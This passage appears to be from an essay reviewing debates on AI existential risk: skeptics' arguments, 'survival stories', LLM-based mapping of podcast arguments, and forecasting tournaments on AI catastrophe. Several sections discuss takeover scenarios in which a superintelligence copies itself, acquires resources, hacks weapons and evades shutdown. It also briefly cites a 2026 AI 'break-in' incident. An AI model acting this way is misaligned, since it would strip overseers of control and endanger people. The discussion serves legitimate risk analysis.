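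The poll asked whether readers found each argument compelling. Some of them discussed asking for numbers, but they had different questions in mind. One wanted to know how far an argument should shift a person's opinion, which depends on where the person starts. Evidence that doubles the odds of a catastrophe moves one person from 50 per cent to 67, but another only from 99 to 99.5. Another reader wanted to know how likely a catastrophe would seem to a person who had seen only that one argument. Combining ten such estimates requires knowing how much the arguments overlap, which a map would have to show.

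### The skeptics' arguments as premises

Proponents' premises have been examined one by one for years, while many skeptics have made their case in interviews and opinion pieces. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the premises of three popular skeptical arguments in the same way.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm that AI does now. It is supposed to do this in four ways: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. In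 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that there may be some trade-off between concern about existential risk and concern about present harm.

Even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would not count against any of Carlsmith's premises, because it is about what people should discuss. A risk can be real even if talking about it has bad effects.

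The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the idea that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or gullibility:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If they can reduce the risk by doing something already worthwhile, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.
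5. So there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

Swoboda and colleagues objected mainly to the fourth line, because people may have to study takeovers to find out which frailties matter. The first line also risks becoming trivial. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still create something dangerous together. A defender could call their lack of coordination a frailty, but by that definition every technological accident comes from frailty, and the premise doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

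The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is the only one of the three that directly concerns whether a catastrophe would happen. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons and fail to turn it off. They could intervene at each point. Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

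Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives offer little protection, because it could earn money, hack into weapons and copy itself. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time and cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

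Their criticism of the later checkpoints is too quick because it assumes a system that can already overcome every human defence. Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, deny that people would let a system gain that much power. A simpler fault in the checkpoint argument is that it concludes that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, which Carlsmith also believes. To argue that one is less likely, a skeptic has to show that people *will* use their opportunities to prevent it. Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. That is a claim about what people will do, and it needs evidence about how they respond to warnings.

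### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask skeptics to explain how humanity would survive. They start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways.

| What saves humanity | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
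|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | AI keeps improving, and AI may speed up its own improvement |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | Everyone has to agree while each party gains by continuing |
| Alignment: the systems have no goal that requires destroying people | Powerful AI destroys humanity | AI and people compete for resources and control |
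| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Powerful AI destroys humanity | Safety methods have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a cultural plateau by prompting a ban on AI, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of passenger airships. The accident would have to be large enough to frighten people, be clearly caused by AI, and have no easy fix. The break-in at Hugging Face met the second condition, but it did little lasting damage and people could blame the design of the test. On alignment, they point out that a harmless system might not end the danger. If a superintelligence left for space, its developers would build another that they could use.

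Oversight looks difficult largely because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of getting through a thousand years would be only about 37 per cent. Carlsmith's argument stops in 2070, so the two arguments cannot be compared directly. Cappelen and colleagues also count it as survival if AI systems run the world's governments but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whereas Carlsmith would count that as disempowerment.

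They describe the four stories as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so they multiply four conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his six. Most of the layers resemble negations of his premises. A technical plateau, for example, means that Possibility is false.

The important difference is that Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the risk, while Cappelen and colleagues' is an upper bound because, as Leonard Dung pointed out, they may have left out ways to survive. In reply, they accepted this in principle but doubted that they had missed much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This comparison makes their method seem more reliable than it is, because people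 know from experience why friends miss parties and have no such experience of species surviving superintelligence.

Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), notes that this approach reverses the usual order, in which most writers assume that humanity will survive and then ask what could go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues welcome the reversal because it puts the burden of proof on skeptics. It helps expose vague optimism, but shifting the burden of proof does not provide evidence. If someone gives a much higher probability of doom when asked for survival stories than when asked for disaster stories, their beliefs are inconsistent, and the reversal does not show which answer to keep.

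### Taking apart a podcast

All these writers chose which arguments to include. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, instead collected arguments from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known optimists and pessimists about AI. They used language models to break each guest's opinion into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their results and produced the final version. All three agreed at least 75 per cent of the time on every task.

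The models sorted premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They also added implicit premises, which a speaker leaves out but needs to reach the conclusion. The researchers ended up with 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find where they first diverged.

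The map of LeCun's argument that sudden extinction scenarios are implausible has twelve premises, four of them implicit. He said that engineers had made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. To apply this to AI, he needs the unstated premise that AI safety will develop in a similar way. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can adequately control superintelligence, would reject that premise without disputing the history of jet engines.

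Truong and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk come mainly from different beliefs about causes, especially about whether designers can control a complex system or whether it will develop properties they can't anticipate. The guests mostly gave forecasts without stating these beliefs. The researchers found no significant disagreement about moral values.

The last finding probably does not hold for the debate as a whole. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith about the Catastrophe premise, which is partly ethical, and podcast guests arguing about extinction have little reason to raise it. The classification also deserves some caution, because the models labelled LeCun's claim that intelligence does not inherently lead to a desire for domination as a statement of fact, although it is close to the centre of the dispute about causes. The models also fill in whatever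 premises would make an argument coherent, which may make a muddled speaker look clearer than they were.

### Weight and context

A list gives every entry one line, however much it matters. Jenner and Treutlein showed that Grace's sixteen gaps are not independent by closing several with a single change. If the gaps were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of being fatal to the case for AI risk, the chance that at least one was fatal would be 81 per cent, and someone could make the case look hopeless by thinking of more small objections.

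Summaries also leave out the circumstances in which people said things. AI Impacts names people who have favourably discussed most of its arguments, in sources from 2001 to 2024, but a footnote gives only an 80 per cent chance that they endorsed the argument even at the time. Swoboda and colleagues say they aimed to present plausible arguments, not to describe accurately what any particular critic believes. They quote Schmidt's 2016 remark about turning the computers off, but add that by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. Without that note, a reader would credit the argument to someone who may no longer accept it.

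## Did writing the case out change anyone's mind?

A published argument and people's beliefs can change independently. Someone who had relied on the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability could adopt Carlsmith's argument, which does not assume one, and be just as worried as before. Carlsmith himself raised his risk estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent without revising a premise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran two projects on whether worried people and skeptics change their minds when they argue with each other.

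### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams and wrote down their reasons. They could win money for persuading others. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

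The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the median forecasts for AI. In this table, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
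| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive explains only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

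Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. They support this with the finding that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were.

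A simpler explanation is that many participants never properly argued with each other. One later wrote that people hardly argued, at least in their group, and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the case in depth. Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described hasty notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that good arguments fail to persuade.

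The way the institute asked its questions may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but even a much smaller one could matter when the estimates are fractions of a per cent.

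### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

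The skeptics read essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had changed their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than expected. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think that a takeover without an existential catastrophe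 was more likely, and one gave no reason.

The project's definition gave a takeover less weight than Carlsmith's argument does. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, there were fewer than a million people or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Someone who expected AI to rule over a large and prosperous human population could therefore give a low figure. But the definition does not explain most of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent.

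Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed in the same way about how to set out the premises, and their exchange also helped people see where they differed without bringing them closer together.

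The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median participant in each group gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. The median skeptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and someone skeptical of a catastrophe by 2100 need not be skeptical of AI risk in general. Several skeptics said that even a 1 per cent risk was alarmingly high.

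Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also produced mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many ended with a more detailed understanding of when it applied.

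### What would change their minds?

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions whose answers, usually expected by 2030, would shift people's estimates of the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising.

A useful crux needs an uncertain answer that would make a real difference. If *C* is the event in question and *U* is an existential catastrophe from AI, a consistent forecaster's estimates satisfy

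P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*)

For example, someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent might think there is a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough that would lower it to 6.2 per cent. Without the breakthrough, their estimate must then rise to 29.7 per cent:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The equation also implies that a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently assign more than a 10 per cent chance to later raising that estimate to 1 per cent.

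The table shows six of the questions. Each cell gives the group's median probability that the event will happen by 2030, followed by its median estimate of the risk if it does.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%; risk 25% | 1%; risk 1% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, the second deadlier | 5%; risk 17% | 0.25%; risk 1.3% |
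| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5%; risk 40% | 2%; risk 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%; risk 2% | 5%; risk 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%; risk 6% | 3%; risk 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30%; risk 28% | 5%; risk 1% |

Answering the first question would narrow the disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. If evaluators found these abilities, the median skeptic would become ten times as worried. If they did not, concerned participants would become somewhat less worried, because years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing.

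Most of the other questions mattered to only one side. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but leave the skeptics' median unchanged, because the skeptics gave little weight to theory. No single event on the list would raise the median skeptic's estimate above about 1.5 per cent or lower the median concerned participant's below 2 per cent. Several of these events together might move participants much further, but they did not say how they would respond to a combination.

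For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Relying on trusted colleagues in this way can be sensible, since one who changes their mind has probably learned something. But if everyone waits for their colleagues to change their minds first, the whole group may respond too slowly to the evidence.

These conditional figures are also unstable. When the concerned group was asked for a ten-minute forecast, their median risk if two increasingly deadly AI events happened was 37 per cent. In a version that allowed about an hour, it was 17 per cent, lower than their median if the events did not happen. A disaster can be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also prompt people to control AI. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about which effect would be stronger, and the concerned participants do not seem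 to have settled the question.

### Which side has forecast better so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
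|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains all four of these results, so they favour the experts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent tests would give. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were wrong. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

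Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to trust them more about the speed of progress, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about catastrophe, because in the later project both sides thought very powerful AI was likely by 2100 and still disagreed about what it would do.

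The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a separate panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both surveys, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Nobody had organised a debate, so the most likely cause is that the panellists saw what AI had become able to do.

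This is agreement about how important AI will be, not necessarily about how dangerous. The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, slightly higher than the median expert's 62 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts gave 12 per cent in 2022 without any assumption about speed, but they were different people, so the figures do not show that experts have become less worried.

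### Have the skeptics heard the arguments?

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the skeptics did not know the case for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for this in a survey of AI experts. "P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had seen little of the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field also found two opposed camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

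If skeptics are unworried because they don't know the arguments, explaining the arguments should make them more worried. But their skepticism could instead explain their ignorance, because people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. The adversarial collaboration helps separate these explanations. Its skeptics read the arguments, discussed them for weeks and could state them accurately, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. However, they were unusual, because they were chosen for having already given low estimates and explained them well. A machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might react differently.

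None of these projects directly tested whether numbered premises persuade people better than an essay. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report worked through his premises, and their overall median estimate rose between the two rounds. But by the second round, more superforecasters had joined and GPT-4 had come out. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers could give one group an essay and another the same argument in numbered steps, and ask both for their estimates before and after reading.

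### Arguments or events?

The superforecasters' reviews did not change Carlsmith's mind much either, though he lowered his estimate somewhat. He was not persuaded by their written arguments, was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

The last of these reasons follows from the same equation as the cruxes. Suppose Carlsmith had put the risk at 10 per cent and expected, with 80 per cent confidence, that the superforecasters would be less worried than he was. If a more worried verdict would have raised his estimate to 14 per cent, the less worried one should lower it only to 9:

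80% × 9% + 20% × 14% = 10%

These figures are invented, but Carlsmith accepted the principle. He would have worried more if the superforecasters had given higher numbers, so he had to worry at least a little less when they gave lower ones. He admitted that he had not written down beforehand what he expected them to say.

Arguments have changed some people's minds about particular steps. Ngo's arguments, for example, eventually changed Turner's mind about the power-seeking theorems. Larger changes in forecasts seem to follow events more often than arguments. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he gave a much shorter forecast, and a major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

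In 2023 the adversarial collaborators estimated the chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The concerned group put it at 10 per cent and the skeptics at 20. AI has since solved many open problems, but neither group had expected such news to change its estimate of AI risk much. The concerned group's median would be 20 per cent if AI solved such problems and about 24 per cent if it didn't, while the skeptics' would be 0.12 per cent if it did and 0.10 per cent if it didn't.

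Patel's change of mind does not contradict this, because it was about how soon AI will surpass people, not whether it will then take control. But the two questions are connected. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought a catastrophe would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If progress could only be rapid or slow, an expert who accepted the survey's estimates and raised the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 50 per cent would have to raise the overall risk from 3.6 to 6 per cent, even without hearing a new argument about alignment.

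Later events bore more directly on loss of control. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a demonstration. It does not by itself settle their best shared crux, which also requires evaluators to find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test. The institute's survey of major risks closed on 10 June, about a month before the break-in, so it cannot show whether the break-in changed anyone's estimate.
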